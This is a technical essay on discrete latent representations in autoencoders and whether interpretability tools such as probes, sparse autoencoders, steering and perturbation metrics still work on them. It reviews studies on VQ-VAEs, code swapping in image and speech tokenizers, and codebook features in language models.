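# Discrete representations in autoencoders and interpretability tools that assume continuous latent spaces

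## What makes a latent space discrete, and what the tools assume

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The encoder turns an input, such as an image or a second of speech, into an internal vector called the latent, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that vector. Training adjusts both parts until the reconstruction is close to the original. Most current generators of images, sound and video use an autoencoder. The blog essay *Generative modelling in latent space* describes the usual method, which is to train an autoencoder, freeze it, and then train a second model to produce new latents for the decoder to turn into pixels or sound.

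The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate, and the latent is drawn at random from the Gaussian distribution they define. A penalty in the training loss, the KL term, pulls this distribution towards a standard Gaussian. Developers now usually scale the penalty down by several orders of magnitude, after which, according to *Generative modelling in latent space*, it does little more than suppress outliers and limit the latents' scale.

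A latent is a vector of unlabeled numbers. Interpretability researchers have built tools for finding human concepts in such vectors, mostly while studying language models. People often describe these tools as assuming a continuous space, where a small change to a vector in any direction causes a small change in the output. Some autoencoders don't have such a space. Their latents may take only certain values or form clusters, or the decoder may jump abruptly from one output to another. Whether this makes the tools' results misleading depends on which kind of discreteness is present and what each tool requires, and discussions of the subject are often vague about both.

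### Three things called discrete

The plainest kind comes from a quantiser. van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, introduced the VQ-VAE, an autoencoder with a codebook: a finite, learned list of K vectors, each of them a code. The encoder produces a vector z, and vector quantisation (VQ) replaces it by the nearest code:

q(z) = cₖ, where k is the j that minimises ‖z − cⱼ‖

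The decoder receives only codes. In one of their experiments, an image of 128 by 128 pixels became a 32 by 32 grid of latents, with 512 codes to choose from at each position. That takes nine bits per position, so the grid uses about 43 times fewer bits than the raw image. The number of possible grids is finite but very large, at 512 to the power of 1,024.

The rule for choosing a code has no useful gradient for training, because a tiny change in z usually leaves the choice unchanged. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore copy the gradient from the decoder's input back to the encoder's output, as though the quantiser were absent. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the gradients from this method, called straight-through estimation, as biased but effective. Two further loss terms move the codes towards the encoder's outputs and the outputs towards their codes.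 *Generative Models* (2026) summarises the aim as making each code stand for a cluster of outputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the VQ-VAE did slightly worse than a continuous VAE with the same architecture, needing 4.67 bits per colour value rather than 4.51.

Later quantisers include finite scalar quantisation, which has no learned codebook, and residual vector quantisation, which works in stages and sums the resulting codes. All of them produce *hard discreteness*, meaning that the quantiser restricts latents to finitely many values. Anyone can establish this from the architecture without running the model.

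Even hard discreteness depends on where in the network one reads the latents, because the vector z just before the quantiser is continuous. *Generative modelling in latent space* reports that one variant of latent diffusion, the method behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, kept the quantiser but treated it as part of the decoder, so its latents were continuous even though the network had a codebook.

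In *emergent clustering*, the latents are free to vary, but during training they gather around certain points or directions without a quantiser. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) reports this in autoencoders whose activation function singles out the coordinate axes. Unlike hard discreteness, this clustering comes in degrees, and detecting it requires examining the latents of many inputs.

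A decoder has a *state-like response* to a feature of the latent if, as the feature changes, the output stays nearly constant and then switches within a narrow interval. This is a property of the decoder, unlike clustering, which is a property of the latents. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied a VAE for 3D shapes that has no quantiser. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a vector into a few component features, and removed single features from the latents in steps of 5 percent. The reconstruction error typically barely changed at first, then rose steeply and levelled off.

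These can occur separately. For example, latents could have two coordinates, each between 0 and 1, with a decoder that draws a grey square whose brightness depends only on the first coordinate.

A latent space can have hard discreteness, clustering or a state-like response without the other two. Suppose a quantiser snaps every latent to a 100 by 100 grid of codes, the training inputs use all the codes about equally, and brightness rises in proportion to the coordinate. The latents are discrete in the hard sense, but they form no clumps, and the square brightens in a hundred barely visible steps with no sudden switch. Clustering occurs by itself if there is no quantiser and the latents gather near the four corners, with the same proportional decoder. Any point can then occur, and moving from one clump to the next takes the square evenly through the greys. A state-like response occurs by itself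 if the latents are spread evenly, again without a quantiser, and the decoder paints black below 0.48 and white above 0.52. The output is then nearly always black or white, although nothing about the latents is discrete.

Real models often combine clustered latents with a decoder that responds in steps. The loss term that pulls encoder outputs towards their codes encourages clustering before the quantiser. Reading the latent before the quantiser makes the quantiser part of the decoder, whose output is then constant within each code's region and jumps at the border. If the codes lie far apart, this response is state-like. But clusters in a plot of latents don't show how the decoder behaves between them.

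### Feature directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

The tools apply to any internal vector h, whether it is the latent of an autoencoder or the activations that one layer of a language model passes to the next. Their common idea is the feature direction, a vector d whose presence in h stands for a concept. If several concepts are present, h is roughly a weighted sum:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

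where b is a constant offset and each weight aᵢ gives the strength of one concept. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak form, on which some features work this way, from a strong form on which nearly all of them do. Much of the practical work gets by on the weak form.

A common way to estimate a direction is the difference in means, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes: average h over inputs that express the concept, average it over inputs that do not, and subtract. Adding the result back in is steering:

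h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the size of the shift. The model's weights stay fixed. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that in a language model, the remaining layers process the altered vector and produce a different output. In an autoencoder, the decoder processes the altered vector and produces the output.

Probes read the same vectors that steering changes. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a simple classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to the vectors at each layer of a network to see how well it could predict the correct label. With two classes, the formula reduces to checking whether w·h + b is positive. The probe is trained separately and doesn't change the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. This error measures linear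 separability, or how well flat boundaries divide the classes. Low error shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not whether the network uses it.

Treating a probe's weights w as a steering vector d is a mistake, even though both are lists of the same length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show why in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Suppose w and d are both (1, 1). If we stretch the first coordinate of the latent tenfold and have the decoder undo the stretch, the autoencoder's outputs stay the same. Keeping the same steering effect now requires d to be (10, 1), while keeping the same probe reading requires w to be (0.1, 1), so the two vectors are no longer identical but about 79 degrees apart.

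Probes and differences in means both require somebody to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second autoencoder that learns from a model's internal vectors and writes each one as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. In the version of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, it works in three steps:

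u = W(h − b), a = TopK(u), ĥ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

The encoder scores every dictionary vector, TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, and the decoder adds up the dictionary vectors, using those k scores as weights. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The dictionary has many more vectors than h has coordinates. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million vectors on GPT-4. Each weight aᵢ is a feature activation. Its support is whether it is nonzero, and its magnitude is how large it is.

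Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, instead learn a threshold θᵢ for each feature. Feature i keeps its score uᵢ if the score exceeds θᵢ, and otherwise gets zero. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the number of active features. The threshold is meant to fix a flaw in earlier SAEs, which kept every positive score. An absent feature's score is low but sometimes positive, so those SAEs activated features that were not present. Lowering all the scores removes these false activations but also makes the true ones too small. A threshold can remove the false activations without changing the magnitude of the features that stay active.

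Under TopK, a rise in one feature's activation can push another feature out of the top k. A threshold determines each feature's activation independently of the others, which is why *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) replaced TopK with a threshold after training, before fitting probes to the activations.

Either way, the SAE contains a discrete choice. An SAE with 512 dictionary vectors, of which exactly eight are active at a time, has about 10¹⁷ possible on/off patterns, and it jumps from one pattern to another. Rajamanoharan and colleagues face the same gradient problem as the VQ-VAE, because their loss is flat almost everywhere as a function of the threshold, and they also use straight-through estimation to get past it. An SAE with k = 1 is even more like a VQ-VAE. If the weight of its single active feature were fixed at 1, it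 would reconstruct every vector (up to the constant offset) as one entry from a list, just as a codebook does. Gao and colleagues warn that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

### What "a continuous latent space" amounts to

SAEs themselves turn features on or off, so the claim that they assume a continuous latent space cannot be quite right as stated. That claim combines four separate assumptions.

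One is that *features add up linearly*. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah calls this "composition as addition" and counts it, with "intensity as scaling", as what makes a representation linear. Additivity does not need continuity. Imagine a speech autoencoder with just four codes, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the first coordinate marks a high voice and the second a loud one. The code for a high, loud voice is the sum of the codes for high and for loud. A linear probe reads off either property without error, and an SAE with two dictionary vectors can rebuild all four codes exactly. Everything here is as discrete as it could be. (A codebook could also scatter its codes with no such pattern, and then both tools would do worse, but the fault would lie in the arrangement.)

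Another assumption is that *a feature's magnitude is meaningful*. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) states the usual form of this assumption, which is that a concept's strength corresponds to how far h extends along the concept's direction. In the four-code example, magnitude gives no information beyond whether the feature is present, because loudness is either 0 or 1. With a state-like decoder, magnitude can mislead, because half the magnitude may have nearly the full effect or nearly none.

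The importance of magnitude varies even within a single study. Yao and colleagues cite a well-known experiment on refusal in language models, in which a vector's length mattered when researchers added it to the activations, but only its direction mattered when they removed that direction from them. SAE pipelines also discard some magnitude information during preprocessing. Gao and colleagues scale every input vector to length one, and *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which applies SAEs to models for robot control, uses a similar normalisation, so the SAE activations there describe a vector's composition and not its overall size.

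Some tools also assume that *small changes have small, measurable effects*. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2025) relies on this assumption in a metric called causal effect strength, which is computed by setting one coordinate of the latent to a fixed value, decoding, and averaging the squared change in the output over many inputs. On VQ-VAEs the metric came out near zero. A quantiser can produce that result because it removes any change to z that doesn't move it into another code's region.

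The last assumption is that *points between two latents are meaningful*. Interpolation depends on this, since it involves decoding a weighted average of two latents and looking for an output that blends the two inputs. Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues (2018) observed in *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer* that autoencoders manage this only "in some cases". To make interpolated outputs more realistic, they added a critic network to the training that tries to detect them. Their latents were already continuous. Continuity makes in-between points available, but it doesn't guarantee that the decoder will produce sensible outputs from them.

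The kinds of discreteness press on these assumptions unevenly. Hard discreteness threatens small changes and in-between points, and it coarsens magnitude. Clustering mainly threatens in-between points, because the decoder has had little practice in the gaps. A state-like response undermines magnitude and small changes, and turns a gradual blend into a switch. None of the three, taken alone, stops features from adding up. The tools lean on the assumptions just as unevenly:

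| Tool | Features add up linearly | Magnitude carries meaning | Small changes have small, measurable effects | Points between latents are meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes | Only for reading a feature's strength, not its support | No | No |
| Linear probe, as classifier | Enough for a flat boundary to separate the classes | No | No | No |
| Linear probe, as regressor | Yes | Yes | No | Only for predicting values missing from its training data |
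| Steering with a feature direction | Yes | Yes | Partly: the shift must have an effect but need not be small | Partly: the shifted vector must land where the decoder still works |
| Perturbation metric, such as causal effect strength | No | Partly: one range must suit every coordinate | Yes | Partly: the decoder must cope with the values it receives |
| Interpolation | No | No | Yes | Yes |

SAEs and probes need additivity far more than they need small changes or in-between points, because they work on vectors the network has already produced and don't require the decoder to handle new ones. Their assumptions are about how concepts are laid out, and *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works these out for the common designs. With a threshold rule, each feature switches on in a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, just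 as a two-class probe does. With TopK, each concept needs its own angular sector. Both a finite set of points and a continuous cloud can meet either condition.

Researchers rarely stop at reading SAE features. To check that a feature matters, they usually remove it or add more of it and watch the output, as Miao and colleagues did with their 3D shapes. The study then has to meet the requirements of steering as well as those of reading. If the decoder's output changes abruptly, a correctly identified feature can seem to have no effect at one strength and a decisive effect at a slightly higher one.

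Researchers have drawn three different conclusions about discreteness. Some think it makes the tools fail, because a method that slightly changes a latent and measures the result gives no information when the change has no effect. Others think it helps, because each code can represent its own feature of the input independently of the others, as *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* suggests. A third view is that continuous structure is the harder case. The standard example comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), which found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles, which no single direction can represent.

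## The view that discrete latents break continuous tools

Researchers usually find out what a latent coordinate does by changing it slightly, decoding, and comparing the outputs. If a quantiser sits between the latent and the decoder, a small change usually leaves the output the same because the quantiser still picks the same code. A researcher who took this at face value would conclude that the coordinate does nothing, even if the whole image depends on which code the quantiser picks.

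The mathematics behind this worry is sound. A quantiser maps every point in a code's cell (the set of points nearest to that code) to the code itself, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the borders between cells. These borders have no volume, which is why *Transformer-VQ* (2023) describes the quantiser's matrix of derivatives as zero "almost everywhere". By the chain rule, the derivative of the decoded output with respect to the latent is the decoder's own derivative multiplied by this zero matrix. A method that ranks coordinates by their true gradient therefore scores them all zero.

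### How far a latent has to move

A zero derivative only rules out an effect from infinitesimally small steps. Longer steps can have one, and it is easy to work out how long they must be. Start at code eᵢ and move a distance s along a unit vector u. Let d = eⱼ − eᵢ be the gap to some other code. The squared distances from the new point to the two codes are:

to eᵢ: s²

to eⱼ: |su − d|² = s² − 2s(u·d) + |d|²

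The new point is nearer to eⱼ when the second expression is smaller. If u·d is positive, that happens when

s > |d|² / (2 u·d)

If u·d is zero or negative, no step along u is long enough to make the quantiser switch to eⱼ. A step straight towards eⱼ has to cover half the gap, and a step at an angle has to cover more. With several codes, the quantiser first switches at the smallest of their thresholds.

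Suppose the codebook contains (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the latent starts at (0, 0):

| Direction of the step | Threshold for (2, 0) | Threshold for (0, 1) | First switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, (1, 0) | 1 | Never | To (2, 0) at 1 |
| Up, (0, 1) | Never | 0.5 | To (0, 1) at 0.5 |
| Diagonal, (1, 1)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | To (0, 1) at 0.71 |
| Left, (−1, 0) | Never | Never | None |

A step of 0.4 in any direction has no effect, nor does a step of any length to the left. Along the diagonal, the latent becomes nearer to (2, 0) than to its starting code at a distance of 1.41, but the quantiser doesn't switch to (2, 0) until 2.12 because (0, 1) is nearer until then. The formula compares a code only with the starting code, so finding later switches requires a comparison with the current code.

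Most latents do not start exactly on a code. If the encoder's output is eᵢ + r, the threshold becomes (|d|² − 2r·d) / (2 u·d). From (0.9, 0), a step of just over 0.1 to the right reaches the cell of (2, 0). A small perturbation therefore changes the output for the few inputs near a border, and it changes those by a full jump. The average over a dataset depends heavily on how many latents lie near borders, and the loss term that pulls encoder outputs towards their codes tends to keep that number low. Halving a small step roughly halves the average squared change, whereas with a smooth decoder it would quarter it. The claim that small perturbations have no effect on the output is therefore right for a typical input but not quite right for an average over many.

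Changing one coordinate at a time makes the problem worse. Suppose two codes differ by c in each of n coordinates. Then |d|² is nc², and a step along a single axis has u·d = c, so the threshold is nc/2. With 64 coordinates, a researcher would have to move one coordinate by 32c, whereas moving all of them together, straight towards the other code, takes a total distance of only 4c. A large codebook may well have another code that is easier to reach along the axis, but single-coordinate sweeps are still an inefficient way to get from one code to another.

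### Before or after the quantiser

The changes discussed so far are made before the quantiser, but one can also change the code vector it outputs. The decoder is an ordinary continuous network, so its output responds to small changes in that vector and its gradient is not zero. However, the decoder received only codes during training, so training did not determine its output for other vectors. For example, suppose the codes are the numbers 0 and 2, and the decoder computes x − x². The slope at code 0 is 1, which suggests that moving to code 2 will raise the output by 2, but the move actually lowers it by 2. The slope is correct, but it describes how the output changes at inputs close to 0, which the autoencoder never uses.

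A trained VQ-VAE usually still contains the straight-through estimator, so software normally returns the decoder's gradient at the code instead of the true gradient at the latent, which is zero. The returned gradient is the same for every latent in the cell, whether the latent lies "close to q or at the boundary of the region", as *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick* (2024) points out. It therefore doesn't indicate how near the latent is to switching codes, which someone planning a perturbation would want to know.

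*NSVQ* (2026) compares this gradient with the one the encoder would receive without a quantiser. The difference is roughly the quantisation error, q(z) − z, multiplied by the local curvature of the loss. It is small when the codes follow the encoder's outputs closely, and it grows when the encoder drifts during training and the codebook lags behind, leaving some codes unused and the rest a poor fit. An attribution method that relies on these gradients should therefore work better when the codebook fits well, which is a weaker claim than that gradients are useless.

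There is some evidence that straight-through gradients are useful. In *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*, Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025) edited images using TiTok, an autoencoder that turns an image into 32 codes from a codebook of 4,096. They used gradient ascent on the vectors just before the quantiser to increase the score from CLIP, a network that rates how well an image matches a text, and computed the gradients with the straight-through estimator. After a few hundred steps, the main subject of a photograph had turned into a different kind of object. A step too short to cross into another code's region still contributes, because the next step starts from where it ended.

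Lao Beyer and colleagues also tried skipping the quantiser and optimising the decoder's input directly. The images became less realistic, with the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower when generated images are statistically closer to real photographs) rising from 15.1 to 17.1. But they matched the text better, as measured by both CLIP and a second network not used in the optimisation. The decoder evidently could handle vectors outside its codebook, though with some loss of realism. With a version of TiTok trained to have continuous latents, the distance was 33.2. The researchers suspect that the quantiser stops the optimisation from exploiting quirks of the scoring network. This gradient-based tool produced more realistic images with the discrete latents than with the continuous ones, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that discreteness breaks such tools.

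### Causal effect strength in six autoencoders

The most direct test of the claim is the 2025 study in which Roy and colleagues introduced causal effect strength (CES). They trained six kinds of autoencoder on five image datasets with three random seeds each, 90 runs in all. Five of the six have continuous latents: the standard VAE and four variants (β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TC-VAE and DIP-VAE-II) whose training encourages separate coordinates to represent separate factors. The sixth is a VQ-VAE with 512 codes. For each of ten latent coordinates, they swept the value from −3 to +3 while holding the others fixed, and compared the decoded images with the unaltered reconstruction:

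CES(k) = average over inputs and swept values v of ‖D(z with zₖ = v) − D(z)‖

Here D is everything from the latent to the output, and the bars stand for the Euclidean distance between two images. In the VQ-VAE, D includes the quantiser, so this is an intervention before it. Averaged over coordinates, the results were:

| Dataset | Standard VAE | VQ-VAE | VQ-VAE as a share of standard | VQ-VAE coordinates with CES above 1 |
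|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (white shapes on black) | 8.231 | 0.166 | 2% | 1 of 10 |
| 3DShapes (rendered coloured scenes) | 22.848 | 9.424 | 41% | 10 of 10 |
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 4.718 | 1.678 | 36% | 7 of 10 |
| CelebA (faces) | 15.863 | 2.274 | 14% | 10 of 10 |
| SmallNORB (grey images of toys) | 3.399 | 1.819 | 54% | 10 of 10 |

The VQ-VAE scores lower than the standard VAE on every dataset, but its score is nearly zero only on dSprites. Roy and colleagues describe its scores as nearly zero on every dataset and blame the quantiser. On SmallNORB, the VQ-VAE's score is more than half the standard VAE's, and all ten of its coordinates pass the study's threshold for being active, compared with nine for the standard VAE. The β-VAE, which has no quantiser, scored 2.369 on SmallNORB and 2.615 on MPI3D, both closer to the VQ-VAE's score than to the standard VAE's.

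On dSprites, though, the failure appears to be real. The VQ-VAE had the lowest reconstruction loss of the six models, and its decoder receives only codes, so the codes must have a large effect on the image. A score of 0.166 reflects almost none of that effect. In one run, four of the ten coordinates scored 1.12, 0.19, 0.13 and 0.09, and the other six scored 0.03 or less. The study interprets this as the model concentrating its information in one coordinate. Given the switching threshold, the sweep may instead have crossed a border often along that axis and seldom along the others, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

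A second metric from the same study, intervention specificity, was above 200,000 for the VQ-VAE on dSprites and about 0.19 for the continuous models. Specificity is the inverse of the entropy of the change across the image, so it is higher when the change is concentrated in fewer pixels. A score of 0.19 means an entropy of about 5.3, which (with natural logarithms) is the entropy of a change spread evenly over some 190 pixels. A score above 200,000 means an entropy below 0.000005. Entropy can be that low when almost nothing changes apart from a pixel or so, and its inverse is then enormous. The gap between the scores therefore doesn't mean that the VQ-VAE's coordinates are a million times more specific, and Roy and colleagues instead suggest using such extreme values as a sign that a quantiser is present.

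The fixed sweep from −3 to +3 is a more serious problem. In a standard VAE, the KL term keeps the latents on roughly the scale of a standard Gaussian, so the sweep covers about three standard deviations each way. A VQ-VAE has no comparable term, and its codes can lie at any distance from one another. In the three-code example, moving right from (0, 0) causes a switch at 1, well within the sweep. Multiplying all the codes and the encoder's outputs by ten, and having the decoder divide by ten first, leaves every reconstruction unchanged but moves the switch to 10. A sweep that stops at 3 then has no effect, so the score can fall to zero.

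The same group later identified a version of this problem in continuous models. According to *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026), sweeping a coordinate over a fixed range combines its influence with the mismatch between the sweep and the values the coordinate normally takes. If the decoder is locally linear and the coordinate's typical spread is 0.1, the fixed sweep overstates its influence tenfold. Their corrected metric sweeps each coordinate over three of its own standard deviations on either side of its mean. They tested it on five continuous VAEs but not on a VQ-VAE, so it is unknown how much of the gap in the table would remain. The correction would make the two models comparable, but it would still change one coordinate at a time, so it might not reach a code that differs in many coordinates.

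In the new experiments, a β-VAE, which has no quantiser, also scored much closer to zero than the VQ-VAE. Its corrected CES on a table of census records was 0.0003, compared with 0.078 for the standard VAE. The β-VAE had failed to learn the data and reconstructed it about twice as badly. Across all 75 models in the study, CES and reconstruction error had a correlation of −0.886. A near-zero score therefore does not prove that a model's latents are discrete. The quantiser is the more likely cause of the VQ-VAE's low score on dSprites because that model reconstructed the images well.

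The obvious control would have been to replace the code at one position in the same VQ-VAE with another from the codebook, decode, and measure the same distance between images. If these swaps had a large effect where sweeps had almost none, the sweep would be at fault. Roy and colleagues proposed such swaps as future work but did not run them. The VQ-VAE also had the lowest score on DCI, a measure of how closely single coordinates match factors such as shape or colour, on each of the four datasets that gave usable values. DCI doesn't perturb the latent, so snapping can't fully explain the model's poor results, although other quantised designs do well on similar measures.

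### Changing whole codes instead

Critics of the view reply that the sweep uses the wrong unit, because a quantised latent changes by whole codes and an intervention should do the same. Several groups have made interventions that change whole codes, but none on the models in the table above.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*, developed CORTEX, a method for finding the codes that an image generator uses for a concept. They applied it to VQGAN, which decodes a 16 by 16 grid of tokens (codes at particular positions). They first trained a classifier to predict an image's category from its grid of code vectors. The best version chose correctly among 1,000 categories 53 percent of the time. To score a token, they took the gradient of the classifier's probability with respect to the vector at that position, averaged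 it over noisy copies of the grid, and kept the largest absolute value. This continuous procedure works on discrete latents because the gradient starts after the quantiser and runs through the classifier, so the quantiser's zero derivative doesn't affect it.

To check the scores, Yang and colleagues covered the corresponding image patches and ran separate, pretrained classifiers on the results. They compared CORTEX with choosing the codes that occur most often in images of the category. With CORTEX, they covered 42 patches per image on average, and the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet-50, fell by 46.6 points from 56.1 percent. With the most frequent codes, they covered 64 patches, and accuracy fell by 41.9 points. CORTEX lowered accuracy more while covering fewer patches, but the test shows only that its tokens lie in regions the classifiers rely on, because it covers parts of finished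 images and does not intervene on the latent.

Another of their experiments does intervene on the latent, and compares the two approaches directly. The task was to turn one species of bird into another by altering 16 of an image's 256 tokens. In one condition, the optimiser selected codes from the codebook using Gumbel-Softmax, a relaxation that makes a discrete choice differentiable. In the other, it adjusted the vectors freely and snapped each one to the nearest code at the end. The probability that the classifier ResNet-18 assigned to the new species started at 0.016 and rose by 0.162 with the first method and 0.127 with the second. In most of the other comparisons, the continuous method likewise achieved between 60 and 80 percent of the gain from selecting codes. Selecting codes is clearly better, but the continuous method should have achieved almost nothing if discreteness broke continuous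 optimisation.

Researchers can also count whole codes. In the text-to-image model DALL-E mini, Yang and colleagues found the codes that best distinguished images of white doctors from images of black doctors. They then generated 2,000 images from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor in a hospital. The codes associated with white doctors appeared 8.55 times per image, compared with 2.32 times for those associated with black doctors.

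Exhaustive search is feasible with a codebook of modest size. Lao Beyer and colleagues tried all 4,096 codes at single positions among TiTok's 32, and at each position kept the code that changed the image most. Many of the resulting images were still valid, and the changes mostly matched the attributes that a separate statistical analysis had assigned to those positions. Copying a token from one image into another also transferred background blur, lighting or sharpness, but pose only sometimes. A small perturbation before the quantiser would not reveal effects like these.

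Trying every possible replacement of one token in an image takes about 131,000 decodings, which is feasible, but trying every pair of replacements takes about 8 billion. The effect of a swap also depends on the autoencoder. TiTok's tokens have no fixed place in the image, so one of them can control the lighting of the whole scene. In a grid such as VQGAN's, a swap mainly alters one patch, and changing a property of the whole image may take many coordinated swaps.

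Speech autoencoders have a similar difficulty, since most of them assign each token to a short stretch of time, while a speaker's voice runs through the entire recording. Paissan, Della Libera and colleagues (2026) therefore built a TiTok-style autoencoder in *Exploring Token-Space Manipulation in Latent Audio Tokenizers*. It compresses five seconds of speech into 250 slots, each holding one of 8,192 codes, and any slot can encode information from the whole recording. To find the slots that matter for an attribute such as speaker identity, they averaged each slot's code vectors for every speaker and measured how much the averages differed. They then copied the slots that differed most from one recording into another.

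Copying five slots transferred much of a voice, with similarity to the target speaker reaching 90.0 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Copying five random slots instead gave 67.8, and copying the five lowest-scoring slots gave 68.1. These controls, which the sweep experiment lacked, show that the choice of slots matters, not just making a change. The test was favourable because both speakers were reading the same sentence, so copying a slot that also encoded words would do little harm to the words.

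Paissan and colleagues avoided that advantage in a second test, on background noise, where the clean recording usually had a different speaker and different words. On one set of noisy recordings, replacing the slots most sensitive to noise raised a standard quality score from 3.29 to 3.58 and cut the word error rate from 16.3 to 9.5 percent. Similarity to the original speaker dropped slightly, from 91.6 to 90.4. On a harder set, the quality score rose by a similar amount, but speaker similarity fell from 91.5 to 86.3, so the swap carried over some of the other speaker's voice. The slots for speaker identity also overlapped with those for accent and gender. Swapping codes works despite the quantiser, but it can't separate properties that the autoencoder stores together.

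## The view that discreteness makes models easier to interpret

In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) argues for discrete codes because they can be compared with ordinary statistical tests. Giving two clips the same code implies that they are alike in some respect, and a test can show whether that is wrong. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a video model represents archery differently from bowling. If each latent is one of eight codes, she can count how often every code occurs in each set of videos and run a chi-squared test on the counts. With continuous latents, practically no vector occurs twice, so she would first have to choose a direction, a distance measure or a classifier.

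A code is also either in use or not, whereas an SAE may give a feature an activation of 0.52. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, point out that such a value is hard to interpret, because the concept might be weakly present in the input or the model might be uncertain whether it is present. A single direction can also carry several features. For example, if a later layer computes x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7 from the magnitude x and acts on the largest, it uses the first when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, object that SAE users have to set arbitrary thresholds to extract concepts from activations.

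This objection is weaker against recent SAEs, because TopK and threshold SAEs set most activations to exactly zero. The only doubt is how to treat weakly active features. Discrete codes also have thresholds, at the borders between cells, but these are learned in training, so the researcher doesn't have to choose them. Bird's remark that current tools rely on separable clusters also supports this view, because a codebook's entries are separate by construction.

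### Running a language model on codes

The best evidence for the view comes from networks that compute with codes. Tamkin and colleagues took trained language models, inserted codebooks into every layer, and trained the models further until they worked with the codebooks in place. Each codebook replaces an activation vector a as follows:

sᵢ = a·cᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖cᵢ‖) for every code cᵢ

a′ = the sum of the k codes with the highest sᵢ

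The score sᵢ is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way. Suppose the codes are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and k is 2. The activation (3, 1) has scores of 0.95, 0.89 and 0.32, so the codebook outputs (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1). The same two codes are chosen, and the output is the same, for (3, 1.2) and for (6, 2), which points the same way as (3, 1) but is twice as long. An SAE could distinguish (6, 2) from (3, 1) by doubling the weights, but a codebook has no weights. Eight codes out of 10,000 can transmit at most 91 bits, compared with 16,384 bits for a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers.

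The codebooks quantise the outputs of the attention heads, the MLP blocks, or both. Attention heads move information between words, while MLP blocks process each position separately. The model then adds each output to the residual stream, a running sum that later layers take as input. The sum itself is not quantised, and if only the attention heads have codebooks, the MLP blocks still add continuous vectors to it. Training combines the usual next-word loss with a term that keeps the codes close to the activations they replace, and uses straight-through gradients.

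Tamkin and colleagues tested this on three small transformers. The first learned sequences from an artificial system with 100 numbered states, each of which can lead to ten others. The second, with 21 million parameters, learned children's stories, and the third, with 410 million, learned Wikipedia articles. In the table, accuracy for the first model is the share of moves in its generated sequences that the system permits. For the other two, it is next-token accuracy.

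| Model | Codebooks on | k | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, 4 layers | None | – | 96.8% |
| Numbers, 4 layers | Attention heads | 1 | 96.4% |
| Numbers, 4 layers | Attention heads and MLP blocks | 1 | 63.7% |
| Numbers, 4 layers | Attention heads and MLP blocks | 128 | 95.8% |
| Stories, 1 layer | None | – | 59.3% |
| Stories, 1 layer | Attention heads | 8 | 57.9% |
| Wikipedia, 24 layers | None | – | 50.5% |
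| Wikipedia, 24 layers | Attention heads | 8 | 46.7% |
| Wikipedia, 24 layers | Attention heads | 64 | 48.4% |
| Wikipedia, 24 layers | MLP blocks | 100 | 42.5% |

Tamkin and colleagues call the loss of accuracy modest. On Wikipedia, a model with 160 million parameters and no codebooks scored 46.8 percent, so using eight codes per head reduced accuracy about as much as shrinking the model by more than half. The codebook model also generated text at half the speed, even with a fast search for the best codes. Starting from a pretrained model improved accuracy, as a randomly initialised one reached only 39 percent on Wikipedia and 52 percent on the number sequences.

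Many codes in the number model were easy to label because they activated only at a particular state. The codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for the best single neurons, with thresholds set to catch the same share of cases. Hundreds of combinations of states and digits had their own codes, but an MLP block in this model outputs only 128 numbers, so one neuron per feature could not have represented them all. Other codes were harder to interpret. Several states sometimes shared a code, usually if similar digits tended to follow them, and some codes activated without any pattern that Tamkin and colleagues could find. They did this analysis on the version with one code per codebook throughout, which makes a forbidden move more than a third of the time.

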